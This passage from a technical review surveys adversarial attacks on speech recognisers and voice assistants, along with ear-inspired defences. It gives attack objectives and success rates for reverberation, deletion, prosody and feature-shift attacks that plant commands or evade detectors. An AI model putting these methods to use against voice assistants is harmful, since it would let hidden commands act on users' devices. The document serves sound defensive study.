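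Research on images offers some evidence in favour of compression. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that compress an image before classifying it, and found that codecs with realistic-looking output were much harder to defeat. Their analysis suggests that gradient masking was not the reason. It is not yet known whether realistic audio codecs have the same advantage. The failure of the straight-through attack on EnCodec is a reason to test them with several kinds of gradient.

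### Would anyone notice?

Neither Hussain et al. nor Prescott et al. report a listening test of their adaptive attacks, so their results don't show whether these defences meet Dompteur's standard of making successful attacks audible.

Hussain and colleagues use decibel levels to argue that the perturbations that defeat the simple transformations are inaudible and those that defeat mel inversion and LPC are audible. Their reference point is −31 dB, which Carlini and Wagner had compared to the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room. The attack on downsampling is slightly quieter than this, at −32.7 dB, and the unsuccessful attack on mel inversion is slightly louder, at −29.4 dB. A difference of about 3 dB in peak amplitude can't establish that one is audible and the other isn't, especially since the measure ignores frequency and masking.

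The perturbation that finally defeated mel inversion had a peak about one-sixth as high as that of the speech (−15 dB), so listeners could probably hear it. But the attack was not designed to hide its noise under the carrier, and adding a masking penalty might have made the noise less obvious.

Prescott and colleagues used the STOI formula to measure intelligibility and the PESQ formula to predict how listeners would rate sound quality. An unaltered recording gets a PESQ score of 4.64. Recordings from the unaware attack on Whisper scored 2.85 at a cap of 0.005 and 1.59 at a cap of 0.02. Random noise with the same caps scored about the same. These scores suggest a clear loss of quality, but they don't cover the recordings made by SoftVQ-PGD. When a codec was in use, Prescott and colleagues scored its output, which the recogniser receives but a bystander never hears.

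Roh and colleagues also relied on formulas rather than listeners, but they acknowledge that a perturbation must occupy the frequencies that codecs preserve if it is to survive compression, and that people can hear it there. At their main setting, the added noise had about a quarter of the energy of the speech, and PESQ was about 1.7. If listeners confirmed that they could hear the noise, compression would have met Dompteur's standard by making the attack audible, even though it failed to stop it.

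## Speech systems built on models of the ear

Codecs and filters clean up a recording before it reaches an ordinary recogniser. Other defences change the recogniser itself. Some replace its usual spectrum with features that imitate the ear or the brain, and one trains it with noise that follows the masking threshold.

Kavalerov, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks*, make the strongest claim for this approach. They argue that if a voice assistant's internal representation were tuned to speech as the brain's is, an attacker would have to change the speech in ways people could hear. In published tests, ear-like features have often made attacks noisier or less damaging, but no test has shown that they force attacks to be audible.

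### Gammatone filters

Each place along the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, responds best to one frequency. Engineers often imitate one such place with a gammatone filter. When the filter receives a single click, its output over time is

$$h(t) = a\,t^{\,n-1}\,e^{-2\pi b t}\cos(2\pi f t + \phi)$$

This is a tone at frequency $f$ that swells and then dies away. The bandwidth $b$ sets how quickly it dies away. The filter's order is $n$, its gain is $a$ and its phase is $\phi$. The filter cuts off sharply above its best frequency and gradually below it, which resembles the tuning of auditory nerve fibres, according to *A neural ensemble correlation code for sound category identification*.

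Like the bands of the Bark scale, gammatone filters get wider as frequency rises. Osses Vecchi, Varnet and colleagues (2022), in *A comparative study of eight human auditory models of monaural processing*, give a standard formula for tuning that implies a width in hertz of

$$w = 24.7\left(4.37\,\frac{f}{1000} + 1\right)$$

The ear's filters have an equivalent rectangular bandwidth of about 133 Hz at 1 kHz and 456 Hz at 4 kHz. The mel bands in most recognisers also widen with frequency, so switching to gammatone filters is a fairly small change.

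Shah and Raj also changed the compression, using a cube root for their gammatone features where mel features use a logarithm. If the value in a nearly silent band rises from one millionth to one thousandth, its natural logarithm rises by 6.9 but its cube root by only 0.09. The cube root could therefore make tiny additions in quiet bands less useful to an attacker. Shah and Raj didn't test mel bands with a cube root, so they can't separate the effect of the filters from that of the compression.

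### Subtracting the neighbours

Sound at one frequency can weaken the ear's response to nearby frequencies, even when the weakening sound is itself too quiet to hear. Shah and Raj call this lateral suppression. Their difference-of-gammatones spectrogram, DoGSpec, imitates it by subtracting a wide filter from a narrow one. Write $G_1[i,j]$ for the weight that narrow filter $i$ gives to frequency bin $j$, and $G_\alpha[i,j]$ for the weight in a filter $\alpha$ times as wide:

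$$G_d[i,j] = G_1[i,j] - G_\alpha[i,j], \qquad \bar G_d[i,j] = \frac{G_d[i,j]}{\sum_{j'} \max(G_d[i,j'],\,0)}$$

The division makes the positive weights add up to 1. Suppose a filter covers five bins, with narrow weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and wide weights of 0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15. The final weights are −1/2, 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 and −1/2. A component of magnitude 6 in the middle bin gives an output of 4. Adding a component of magnitude 2 to each outer bin reduces the output to 2.

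The weights of each original filter add up to 1, so the weights of their difference add up to zero. A spectrum that is flat across the whole filter therefore produces no output, and the recogniser mostly receives peaks that stand out from their surroundings. Faint, uniform hiss should do little harm. But an attacker can exploit the suppression by adding energy beside a peak, which weakens the recogniser's response to that peak.

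DoGSpec takes no more computation than mel features. FreqMask, Shah and Raj's frequency-masked spectrogram, is the Dompteur-like filter described earlier. It takes more computation because it has to calculate masking thresholds. To keep the code simple, Shah and Raj treat every frequency as a masker instead of picking out the peaks.

### Noisier attacks that still succeed

Shah and Raj's ten-recording test of Qin and colleagues' attack on the Conformer also covered the gammatone features and DoGSpec.

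| Input to the recogniser | WER on clean speech | SNR of the attacked files | WER against the attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel spectrum | 5.25% | 21.3 dB | 6.62% |
| Plain log spectrum | 4.66% | 15.0 dB | 3.68% |
| Gammatone | 4.65% | 15.2 dB | 13.24% |
| FreqMask | 5.71% | 10.8 dB | 19.12% |
| Gammatone with FreqMask | 5.02% | 10.1 dB | 7.35% |
| DoGSpec | 5.27% | 8.6 dB | 0.00% |

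DoGSpec matched the accuracy of log-mel features on clean speech, and the attack needed about 19 times as much noise energy against DoGSpec. The attack still produced the exact target phrase for all ten recordings. The difference in noise energy shrinks to 6.6 dB when DoGSpec is compared with gammatone features, the fairest baseline for judging the subtraction. With a larger recogniser, the Branchformer, DoGSpec lowered the SNR from 25.1 to 13.6 dB.

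Shah and Raj expect an attack at 8.6 dB to be "very perceptible" and to make the speech harder to understand, but they ran no listening test. They may be right that the noise is very perceptible, although this attack places it where the carrier should cover it. Their claim that it makes the speech harder to understand is more doubtful, because the noise has only about one-seventh of the speech's energy and people can usually follow speech in much louder noise.

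The attack reproduced the phrase least accurately against FreqMask, yet it added less noise than it did against DoGSpec, where it succeeded completely. The gradient masking that Shah and Raj suspect could explain this, but it doesn't fit the gammatone results well, because adding the same deletions to gammatone features made the attack more accurate, lowering the WER for the attacker's phrase from 13.24% to 7.35%. With only ten recordings, one or two that resisted the attack could explain either difference.

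In an untargeted attack, DoGSpec lost the least accuracy at every noise level. The plain log spectrum came second, ahead of the gammatone features and both masked versions. Only its logarithm models the ear, so closeness to human hearing doesn't explain the ranking.

DoGSpec's advantage was also less consistent in ordinary noise. Noise raised the Conformer's WER by 21.0 points with DoGSpec and 23.7 with log-mel. In three other tests, DoGSpec did worse than log-mel, by 0.4 points on audiobooks with the Branchformer, 1.8 on TED talks and 2.9 on Spanish speech.

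### Features from the auditory cortex

Kavalerov and colleagues went beyond the ear to the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound. Neurons there respond to patterns in frequency and time, such as energy that pulses several times a second or glides upwards in pitch. Researchers had measured these responses in ferrets, and Kavalerov and colleagues turned the measurements into 48 fixed filters, covering four speeds of change, six widths of pattern and two directions of movement.

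The researchers put the cortical filters into a copy of Amazon's wake-word detector, the small network that listens for "Alexa". The attackers had white-box access and backpropagated through the filters to search for universal perturbations, single sounds that disrupt detection whatever recording they are added to. At the same level of distortion, these sounds always disrupted the cortical detector less than they disrupted the original.

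This experiment couldn't test the claim that imperceptible attacks would be impossible. Kavalerov and colleagues report that the noise was audible as a consonant-like hiss even at an SNR of 25 dB. They left masking-based attacks to later work and didn't test perturbations made for a single recording, which give the attacker more freedom than universal ones.

The design itself makes the claim doubtful. Kavalerov and colleagues note that the magnitudes of the cortical responses are enough to rebuild the spectrogram, so the filters rearrange the fine detail without removing much of it. The detector also adds the original spectrogram back in after the cortical filters. Training randomly drops 90% of that input, but dropout is normally switched off in use, which would let an attacker bypass the filters through the original spectrogram.

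The cortical detector was slightly less accurate at strict settings. When the researchers allowed one false alarm every ten hours, it missed 10% of wake words, compared with 7% for the original. At one false alarm per hour, both missed 5%.

### Noise inside a model cochlea

Neurons respond a little differently each time the same sound arrives. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) tested whether this variability protects against attacks. Their model passes sound through 211 filters spaced like the ear's, extracts the slowly changing loudness in each band, compresses it and adds random noise. A standard neural network then identifies which of 793 words occurs in the middle of a two-second clip.

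The noise turns one recording into a cloud of slightly different representations, and the network learns to give the same word for all of them. A small perturbation tends to leave the representation inside that cloud. Too much noise makes the clouds of different words overlap. The network resisted attacks best when the average signal was only about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the noise.

The attacks were untargeted and had white-box access. Random noise makes the gradient random, so Dapello and colleagues averaged it over eight draws at each of 32 steps. Longer searches did more damage and extra draws made no difference, which suggests that the gradient was guiding the attack properly. Some of the protection remained when they trained with noise but switched it off for the attack, so a noisy gradient can't fully explain it.

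With the noise on, the network was almost as robust as one trained on adversarial examples, and it took 18 hours to train instead of 114. The undefended network in this comparison had the same cochlear filters, so the improvement over it came from the noise. The experiment doesn't show whether noise in an ordinary spectrogram would have worked as well.

Dapello and colleagues chose the noise level using perturbations in which no sample could exceed 1% of the recording's average (root-mean-square) level, so the SNR was at least 40 dB. These perturbations were far quieter than the attacks on DoGSpec. Dapello and colleagues were studying how noise affects neural representations and say they weren't trying to build a fully defended system.

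### Training with noise shaped by the masking threshold

In September 2026, Shamsaie and Modarressi proposed psychoacoustically aligned latent smoothing (PALS), a defence for full-duplex voice assistants, which listen while they speak. PALS uses a model of hearing only during training. The assistant's codec converts sound into 12.5 lists of numbers per second and replaces each list with entries from eight codebooks. A language model produces the reply from those entries.

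PALS adds noise in two places:

- **In the waveform**, the noise follows the masking threshold, so it is strongest where an attacker could hide the most sound.
- **In the codec's numbers before quantisation**, the noise is larger in the directions in which real speech varies most around the nearest codebook entry.

Training then rewards the assistant for responding to the noisy version as it does to the clean one:

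$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{post}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,p_{\text{noisy}}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{post}}$ is the ordinary training loss. The second term is zero when the two response distributions match and grows as they diverge, and $\beta = 4$ sets its weight. The finished assistant runs without added noise.

Shamsaie and Modarressi justify the shape of the waveform noise by proving that it is the most random noise possible for a given power at each time and frequency. The proof doesn't support their conclusion that a defender who knows only the attacker's power budget can do no better. An attacker searches for the most damaging perturbation, and the most random noise need not prepare a network for it.

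The table gives success rates for attacks kept at or below the masking threshold. The speech-quality score is an automatic estimate, and higher is better.

| Defence | Attacker's chosen response | Assistant silenced | Safety rules broken | Speech quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 88.4% | 76.2% | 3.91 |
| Training with plain Gaussian noise | 41.5% | 39.8% | 33.0% | 3.78 |
| Training on adversarial examples | 19.4% | 17.2% | 15.8% | 3.70 |
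| PALS | 8.3% | 11.2% | 9.1% | 3.82 |

PALS outperformed the other defences on all three attacks and reduced speech quality only slightly. The model of hearing seems to account for only part of this protection. When Shamsaie and Modarressi removed the threshold-shaped noise, the success rate for chosen responses rose from 8.3% to 14.9%, still far below 91.7%. They didn't test equally strong noise of another shape in its place, so even that 6.6-point difference may come from waveform noise in general.

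### What the guarantee covers

A second version, PALS-Certify, comes with a mathematical guarantee. It adds noise to the codec's numbers in use as well as in training, collects 1,000 noisy decisions and takes the most common. A "decision" here is one of nine broad kinds of response. Suppose one kind has probability at least $p$ under the noise, where $p$ is more than one half. The decision then can't change as long as the attack's effect on the codec's numbers, $\delta_z$, satisfies

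$$\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta_z\|_2 \le \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

$\Sigma$ describes the shape of the noise and $\sigma$ its size, which is 0.25. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The guarantee works because a small shift in the input changes the probabilities too little to overturn a clear majority. The proof allows for abrupt jumps, so it also covers the codec's quantiser.

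The number of draws limits the guaranteed radius. Even if all 1,000 draws agree, they establish only that $p$ is at least 0.9931, with 99.9% confidence. That corresponds to 2.46 standard deviations, so the radius can't exceed 0.25 × 2.46, or 0.616. PALS-Certify could guarantee 47% of decisions at a radius of 0.5.

The proof requires the shape of the noise to stay fixed, but PALS changes it from frame to frame during training. The proof's limit also applies to changes in the codec's numbers, not in the sound. To convert it into a limit on changes in the sound, Shamsaie and Modarressi estimated how much the encoder magnifies small changes in 10,000 recordings and used the 95th percentile. The encoder magnified changes by more than that in about one recording in twenty, so the converted limit is an estimate and is not guaranteed to hold.

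By that estimate, the guarantee covers perturbations up to about 26 dB below the masking threshold, or one four-hundredth of its power. The attacks in the experiments ranged from 20 dB below the threshold up to the threshold itself, so the guarantee covers none of them. It also doesn't apply to the version of PALS meant for everyday use. Shamsaie and Modarressi state both limits.

### Attackers who stay below the threshold

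The attacks on PALS were adaptive. The attackers had full knowledge of the trained assistant, and each attack ran for 1,000 steps from five starting points. PALS adds nothing at run time, so an ordinary white-box attack on the trained assistant already accounts for the defence.

The gradient is a possible weakness in the attack. The attackers used the straight-through method to get past the quantiser, and the same method gave Prescott and colleagues a misleadingly weak attack on other neural codecs. The method clearly worked against the undefended assistant, but PALS training could have made its gradient less informative. An attack with a softened quantiser would help to settle whether it did.

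No attack could exceed the masking threshold, so all the successful ones, including the 8.3% that got past PALS, were inaudible according to the hearing model. PALS makes successful inaudible attacks rare, but it does not achieve Dompteur's aim of making every successful attack audible.

Nobody knows how well PALS would resist slightly louder attacks. Earlier targeted attacks often worked well only when they could exceed the threshold by 10 dB or more, and a busy user may not notice sound at that level. PALS would offer little practical protection if the success rate returned to 90% at 3 dB above the threshold, but substantial protection if that took 20 dB. The published results don't indicate which is more likely, because success stayed below 9% from −20 to 0 dB, a hundredfold increase in permitted power. Testing louder attacks would also help to show whether the assistant is robust or the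 search is failing.

### Which parts of hearing they copy

Osses Vecchi and colleagues compared eight detailed models of hearing. Between them, they include the outer and middle ear, the cochlea, the hair cells that turn vibration into electrical signals, the auditory nerve, and later centres that respond to fluctuations in loudness. Activity in the nerve jumps when a sound begins and then settles, which is called adaptation. The defences leave out most of what these models include.

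| Defence | What it copies | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Gammatone features | Filter widths, compression | Masking thresholds, hair cells, adaptation |
| DoGSpec | Filter widths, compression, suppression by neighbouring frequencies | Masking thresholds, hair cells, adaptation |
| FreqMask | Threshold in quiet, frequency masking, compression | Temporal masking, hair cells, adaptation |
| Cortical features | The cortex's preference for certain patterns in time and frequency | Masking thresholds, hair cells, adaptation |
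| Noisy cochlear model | Filter widths, compression, random variation | Masking thresholds, hair-cell detail, adaptation |
| PALS | Masking thresholds, in training noise only | Any model of the ear at run time |

Gammatone filters also keep the same width at every volume, but real cochlear filters generally widen as sound gets louder. In two of the models that Osses Vecchi and colleagues tested, the filters were on average 2.3 and 3.05 times the standard width at 100 dB. None of these defences models both ears. The front end in *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* does, and it preserves the fine timing of sound waves up to about 3.8 kHz.

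Modelling more of the ear's processing doesn't reliably improve robustness. Shah and Raj also tested features called PNC, which combine gammatone-style filters with temporal masking and noise suppression. The targeted attack needed less noise against PNC (an SNR of 13.4 dB) than against DoGSpec, and PNC did no better than plain gammatone features in the untargeted attack.

Fuller models are slow to run, which has been one obstacle to using them. The slowest in the comparison took 2.5 seconds to process one second of sound in a single frequency channel. *An Efficient Neural Network for Modeling Human Auditory Neurograms for Speech* (2025) describes a network that imitates a detailed model of the auditory nerve, including hair cells and adaptation. The network is fully differentiable, so developers could train a recogniser through it, and attackers could compute gradients through it. No published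 defence appears to use it yet.

### From an ear to a listener

If a speech system's output depended only on what a person perceives in a recording, any attack that changed the output would also change what the person perceives. Building the system on a model of the ear doesn't guarantee this, because the ear passes on differences that people never consciously perceive, and a neural network that receives those differences can learn to depend on them.

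Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, showed that a network with a realistic model of the ear can differ greatly from human listeners in which sounds it recognises as words. They took two word-recognition networks with cochlear front ends and adjusted random noise until a chosen stage of the network responded to it almost exactly as it did to a spoken word. The networks still recognised the word. Twenty listeners chose from the same 793 words, and their recognition fell sharply for sounds matched at the later stages, which they heard as noise.

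Training on adversarial examples made these sounds easier for people to recognise, especially when the training perturbations were applied after the cochlear stage, but many were still unrecognisable. Among the networks trained this way, Feather and colleagues found no obvious link between how well a network resisted attacks and how well people recognised its sounds.

These sounds show that such a network can recognise a word where people hear only noise. A listener would notice a command made this way but would not understand it. The sounds are not faint changes to a carrier, so they don't show that such a network can be fooled inaudibly.

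## Attacks that alter speech without adding noise

Perception-based defences are designed to force attackers to make audible changes, on the expectation that people will notice something wrong. That is reasonable when the change is added noise, since a burst of hiss over clean speech sounds odd. But people accept many versions of the same sentence as ordinary speech, whether it is spoken quickly or slowly, in a tiled kitchen or over a bad phone line. If a recogniser mishears some of these versions, an attacker can search for one of them instead of quiet noise. The change would be obvious next to the original, but a listener who hears only the altered recording has little reason to find it odd.

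Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued directly against Dompteur in *AdvReverb*. They accepted that its filter removes hidden noise and that noise strong enough to survive the filter is audible, so they proposed leaving the change audible and making it sound natural.

### Deleting the weak parts of speech

*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier attack that only removes sound. It splits a recording into frequency components, deletes every component weaker than a threshold, and rebuilds the sound from the rest. The attack raises the threshold if the recogniser still gets the words right, and lowers it to restore some quality if the recogniser fails. This search takes at most 15 queries and requires no knowledge of how the recogniser works. One system transcribed an altered "no evil" as "Kenansville". The attack was meant for people evading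 automated phone surveillance, who need the transcript to be wrong but not in any particular way.

Deletion still produces a mathematical perturbation $\delta$, which is the deleted sound with its sign inverted. Removing components that hold 1% of the energy gives an SNR of 20 dB. But the listener hears speech with some faint parts missing, without a second sound added.

The attack eventually made five recognisers, including two from Google, fail at least 85% of the time on recordings of 1,000 common English words. The distortion, measured by mean squared error, stayed below that of GSM, the codec of older mobile networks. Abdullah and colleagues also attacked whole sentences by deleting half the components in a single speech sound, about 31 milliseconds long. Facebook's recogniser then transcribed "masquerade parties tax one's imagination" as "stop".

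Dompteur's filter alters a recording in much the same way as the Kenansville attack, but as a defence. Retraining Kaldi on filtered speech restored most of the accuracy lost to the filter, so it might also make mild versions of the attack less effective. It may not help against stronger versions, because the attack chooses which components to remove by strength alone and can delete sounds that people hear. Eisenhofer and colleagues did not evaluate untargeted attacks, so their results don't show whether retraining would help.

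The user study does not fully support its conclusion that the attack was no obstacle to comprehension. Sixty-one people transcribed a one-minute phone conversation that contained some altered stretches. One participant transcribed "How's work going?" as "posmothdro?". Accuracy was 98% on unaltered speech and 90% on altered speech, with a p-value of 0.024. Abdullah and colleagues called the difference non-significant because they had chosen a significance level of 0.01. At the usual level of 0.05, the drop in accuracy would be significant.

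The study also measured whether people understood the speech, but not whether they noticed anything odd about it. Even a test of that would be lenient over a phone line, because callers expect some distortion.

### Shaping the change like an echo

In a room, speech reaches the listener directly and also as many delayed, weaker reflections. Engineers describe a room by its impulse response $r$, which gives the strength of the reflection at each delay. Applying it to a recording is called convolution:

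$$x'(n) = \sum_m r(m)\,x(n-m)$$

If $r$ is 1, 0, 0.5, each sample returns two samples later at half strength. Real responses are much longer.

The AdvReverb attack cuts the carrier into segments that follow its speech sounds, and gives each segment its own short impulse response $r_k$. All of them start as a response measured in a real room, $r$. The attacker then adjusts them by gradient descent:

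$$\text{minimise } \; \ell(x',t) + \alpha\left(\|x * r - x'\|_2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|r - r_k\|_2\right)$$

Here $*$ is convolution, $K$ is the number of segments and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty pulls the result towards the carrier with a real echo on it, whereas earlier attacks pulled it towards the untouched carrier.

Within a segment, convolution can only strengthen or weaken frequencies that the speech already contains, so the change rises and falls with the voice and leaves no steady hiss in the pauses. The change is also mostly in the loud parts of the spectrum, which a filter like Dompteur's lets through. Chen, Lu and colleagues made Wav2Vec 2.0 output a chosen command in 95% of attempts.

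They also tried an attack that Eisenhofer and colleagues had not reported, which both stays under the masking threshold and accounts for Dompteur's filter. It succeeded in 92% to 100% of attempts despite the filter, but that left open whether people could hear it.

Thirty volunteers scored each clip from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to be a noisy adversarial example. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cutoff where listeners miss attacks as often as they wrongly flag harmless clips, with 0.50 being the rate for guessing.

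| Attack | Ignoring the filter | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Noise under the masking threshold | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Altered reverberation | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The masking row supports Dompteur, because getting past the filter made the noise easy to spot. Reverberation was much harder to spot, but a rate of 0.22 is still far from chance. At that cutoff, listeners caught 78% of the adapted attacks.

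The test also favoured reverberation attacks over noise attacks. Listeners compared the noise attacks with clean recordings, but compared the reverberation attacks with recordings that had a genuine echo. This comparison is fair if the user expects a room sound, but it understates how noticeable the attack is if the attacker has altered a studio recording. The instructions also asked about noisy clips, so listeners may have overlooked an odd echo.

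This was also not a test of the full Dompteur system. As the filter got stricter, the word error rate on ordinary speech rose above 50%, while Dompteur's stays below 8%. Chen, Lu and colleagues had apparently put the filter in front of recognisers that had not been trained on filtered speech. Their listening test used a margin of 4 dB, well below the 12 dB that Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend.

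The attack also exposes a problem with measuring audibility by SNR. Compared with the clean original, the altered recordings had an SNR below −4 dB, meaning the difference had more than 2.5 times the energy of the speech. Recordings with a genuine echo had a similarly low SNR. SNR counts ordinary room echo as heavy noise, so a low value can't establish that a listener would notice an attack.

The same problem can make an attack look better than it is. Chen and colleagues' 2026 work on audio-language models also shaped perturbations to resemble reverberation, and reported an SNR of 29.3 dB and a PESQ score of 3.16 for speech. Both were measured against a version of the original that already had an echo, so neither figure includes the change caused by the echo itself. The work involved no human subjects, so only computed metrics support the word "imperceptible" in the paper's title.

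### Rebuilding speech from shifted features

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an attack that replaces the whole waveform. The attack uses two existing neural networks without changing either. The encoder, WavLM-Large, which was trained on large amounts of speech, turns each short frame of speech into a list of numbers that captures its sounds and the speaker's voice. The attacker shifts these numbers, and the vocoder, HiFi-GAN, turns them back into a waveform.

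Write $E$ for the encoder, $V$ for the vocoder and $\delta$ for the shift, which here applies to the features and not to the sound:

$$x' = V(E(x) + \delta), \qquad \frac{\|\delta\|}{\|E(x)\|} \le \rho$$

The budget $\rho$ is 0.1, so the shift can be at most a tenth as large as the features. This limit applies to the recording as a whole, so an attacker can leave most frames nearly unchanged and shift a few by much more than a tenth.

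The attack looks for the shift that makes the correct transcript $y$ least probable, while keeping the speech smooth:

$$\text{maximise } \; -\log p(y \mid x') - \lambda\left(\frac{J(E(x)+\delta)}{J(E(x))} + \alpha\,\frac{B(x')}{B(x)}\right)$$

The probability $p$ comes from Whisper-small, an OpenAI speech recogniser. $J$ measures how much the features jump from one frame to the next, and $B$ is the share of energy above 6,000 Hz, where vocoders tend to leave harsh artefacts. The weight $\lambda$ is 1. The search takes 50 steps, or about ten seconds per recording.

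The objective compares the result with the original recording only through these two ratios, and it contains no masking threshold. The result sounds natural mainly because the vocoder has learned to produce speech, so it turns small shifts into slightly different speech instead of hiss. Larger budgets caused more errors but clearly damaged the quality. Rebuilding the audio added few errors by itself. When Liao and colleagues removed the part of the objective that attacks the recogniser, Whisper-small's WER was 6.6%, against 4.75% on the original recordings.

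The table gives the WER of Whisper-small on English audiobooks. For comparison, it includes VMI-FGSM, the noise-adding attack that remained most effective overall against the defences. Adversarial training means training the recogniser on attacked recordings, and the ranges cover four versions of it.

| Defence | No attack | Added noise (VMI-FGSM) | Shifted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 78.84% | 75.43% |
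| Low-pass filter | 6.45% | 42.04% | 68.39% |
| WaveGuard | 6.76% | 55.36% | 57.03% |
| AudioPure | 6.17% | 42.38% | 70.86% |
| Adversarial training | 5.70–5.86% | 30.29–39.14% | 67.23–71.26% |

Shifting features works no better than adding noise against the undefended recogniser, but it works better once there is a defence. AudioPure nearly halved the errors caused by added noise but barely reduced those caused by shifted features. A likely reason is that AudioPure removes whatever doesn't resemble clean audio, and the vocoder's output already resembles it.

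WaveGuard is the exception, as it reduced the damage more than any other defence in the table and left the two attacks less than two points apart. Liao and colleagues used it only to repair recordings and don't report how many it would have flagged by comparing transcripts.

The attack used only the undefended Whisper-small and took no account of any defence, so an adaptive version could do more damage than the table shows. The altered recordings also fooled recognisers not used in the search, though less reliably. The WER was 53% for Whisper-large and 42% for a version of Wav2Vec 2.0. In a small test with a loudspeaker and smartphones, the WER was 78%, compared with 7% for unaltered speech played the same way.

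### What ten volunteers heard

The altered speech scored slightly lower than the original on three automatic predictors of listeners' ratings, whose scales run to 5. DNSMOS fell from 3.07 to 2.95, NISQA from 3.71 to 3.53 and UTMOS from 3.76 to 3.59. VMI-FGSM scored between 2.5 and 2.8 on all three. The predictors measure whether a clip sounds like decent speech without comparing it to the original, so fluent speech in the wrong voice would also score well. They are therefore better suited to testing whether listeners would notice something wrong with a clip than whether two clips sound the same.

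Liao and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to judge two sets of 100 samples. In the first set, volunteers heard the original and altered versions together and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. In the second, they heard only altered clips and reported no noticeable distortion or suspicious artefacts in 92% of them. Their transcripts of the altered clips had a word error rate of 5.47%, about the same as Whisper-small's on clean speech.

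The single-clip result is the most relevant to home users, who have no original to compare with. The test was also fairly demanding, because the volunteers, unlike ordinary users, knew to listen for faults.

However, Liao and colleagues report no pairs in which both clips were identical, so there is no way to tell how often these volunteers would have heard a difference that wasn't there, or said "no difference" out of habit. The results could therefore overstate or understate how noticeable the attack is. If volunteers also flagged 8% of identical pairs, for example, that would suggest they couldn't hear the alterations. Ten people is a small group, and Liao and colleagues call for larger studies.

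### Would Dompteur stop it?

Liao and colleagues didn't test Dompteur, but its filter may not remove the change. The change is in sound that people hear as words, which Dompteur deliberately keeps. The low-pass filter in the table, which is similar to Dompteur's band limits but cruder, still left a WER of 68%.

Dompteur's recogniser might still resist the attack, because it is a version of Kaldi, whose design differs greatly from Whisper's, and the attack was much less effective when transferred to other designs. An attacker with full access could run the search through Dompteur itself, so an experiment should test that.

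Even if the feature attack succeeded completely, it wouldn't refute the published claim for Dompteur, which concerns targeted attacks. The feature attack only causes errors, so it could garble captions or keep a call out of a searchable archive, but it can't make a voice assistant open a garage.

### Why errors are easier to hide than commands

Let $d(y')$ be the smallest change that makes a recogniser output the text $y'$. An attacker who only wants an error can choose whichever wrong text is closest, while an attacker who wants the phrase $t$ has no choice:

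$$\min_{y' \neq y} d(y') \le d(t)$$

The quietest untargeted attack is never louder than the quietest targeted one. The gap should be wide for sentences, because a targeted attack must produce every word of a command in the right order, while an untargeted attack needs only one wrong word. That error often causes others, since many recognisers use earlier words to predict later ones.

Requiring the altered speech to sound natural makes a targeted attack even harder. People would accept only a limited range of ways to say "turn off the kitchen light". A targeted attacker has to find one that the recogniser transcribes as "open the garage", while an untargeted attacker can use any that it transcribes incorrectly.

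Forcing a speech recogniser to output a chosen word is harder than making it output any wrong word, even when there are only a few dozen possible words. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that works inside a neural codec, against a system that recognises single spoken keywords. The attack succeeded 96.58% of the time when any wrong word would do and 77.65% when the attacker chose the word. All five rival attacks in the comparison also succeeded more often without a chosen word, though for two of them the gap was under two percentage points.

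Planting the same command in several systems is even harder. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) presents a tool that protects speakers from unwanted transcription by altering their speech in a similar learned space. Different recognisers didn't always produce the same text from the same altered recording. This doesn't matter for privacy, but it would hinder an attacker trying to plant one command in every system.

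### Commands in a natural voice

AdvReverb is a targeted attack that sounds natural. *SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes another, which changes the prosody (pitch, rhythm and loudness) of speech. A generative model re-speaks the recording with a different delivery, and the attacker searches for a delivery that the recogniser transcribes as the chosen phrase. The attacker sees only the transcripts and needs about 1,150 queries on average. Across five recognisers, including services from Google and Microsoft, 84.9% of attempts produced the exact phrase.

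Success rates were generally higher when the target phrase shared speech sounds with the original. "Open the door" always worked, while a command to transfer a thousand dollars worked 73% of the time.

Yu and colleagues had 168 people rate clips for quality and naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5. The altered speech averaged 3.58, close to 3.77 for the originals and far above 1.89 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. When people transcribed the clips, they got 4.68% of words wrong in the altered speech and 2.15% in the originals. Each group contained only four clips, so the choice of clips could have moved the averages. Naturalness ratings also don't measure whether listeners were suspicious. A strange delivery might bother listeners who know the speaker's voice, even if they would rate the same delivery highly from a stranger.

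Automatic detectors built for added noise can miss these attacks too. One such detector compares the transcript of a recording's first half with the transcript of the whole, because added perturbations often stop working when part of the recording is missing. In Yu and colleagues' test, it scored an AUC of 0.92 against added noise but only 0.534 against altered prosody, barely better than guessing. Abdullah and colleagues got almost the same result, 0.527, for deleted components, after excluding the one-fifth of their altered recordings that produced no transcript.

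Attackers may not need to give up noise if they can choose a carrier that distracts listeners from it. *Hearing Without Noticing?* describes an attack that hides commands in music chosen to distract listeners. In a study with 200 participants, 55.6% mistook the altered recordings for harmless audio.

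## How audibility is measured

Researchers judge whether people would hear an attack by calculating a score from the sound files or by asking listeners. The scores are easy to calculate and repeatable, but most of the formulas were designed for other purposes. Listening tests are more direct, but a test that can show that people hear a perturbation often can't show that it is inaudible.

### The size of the perturbation

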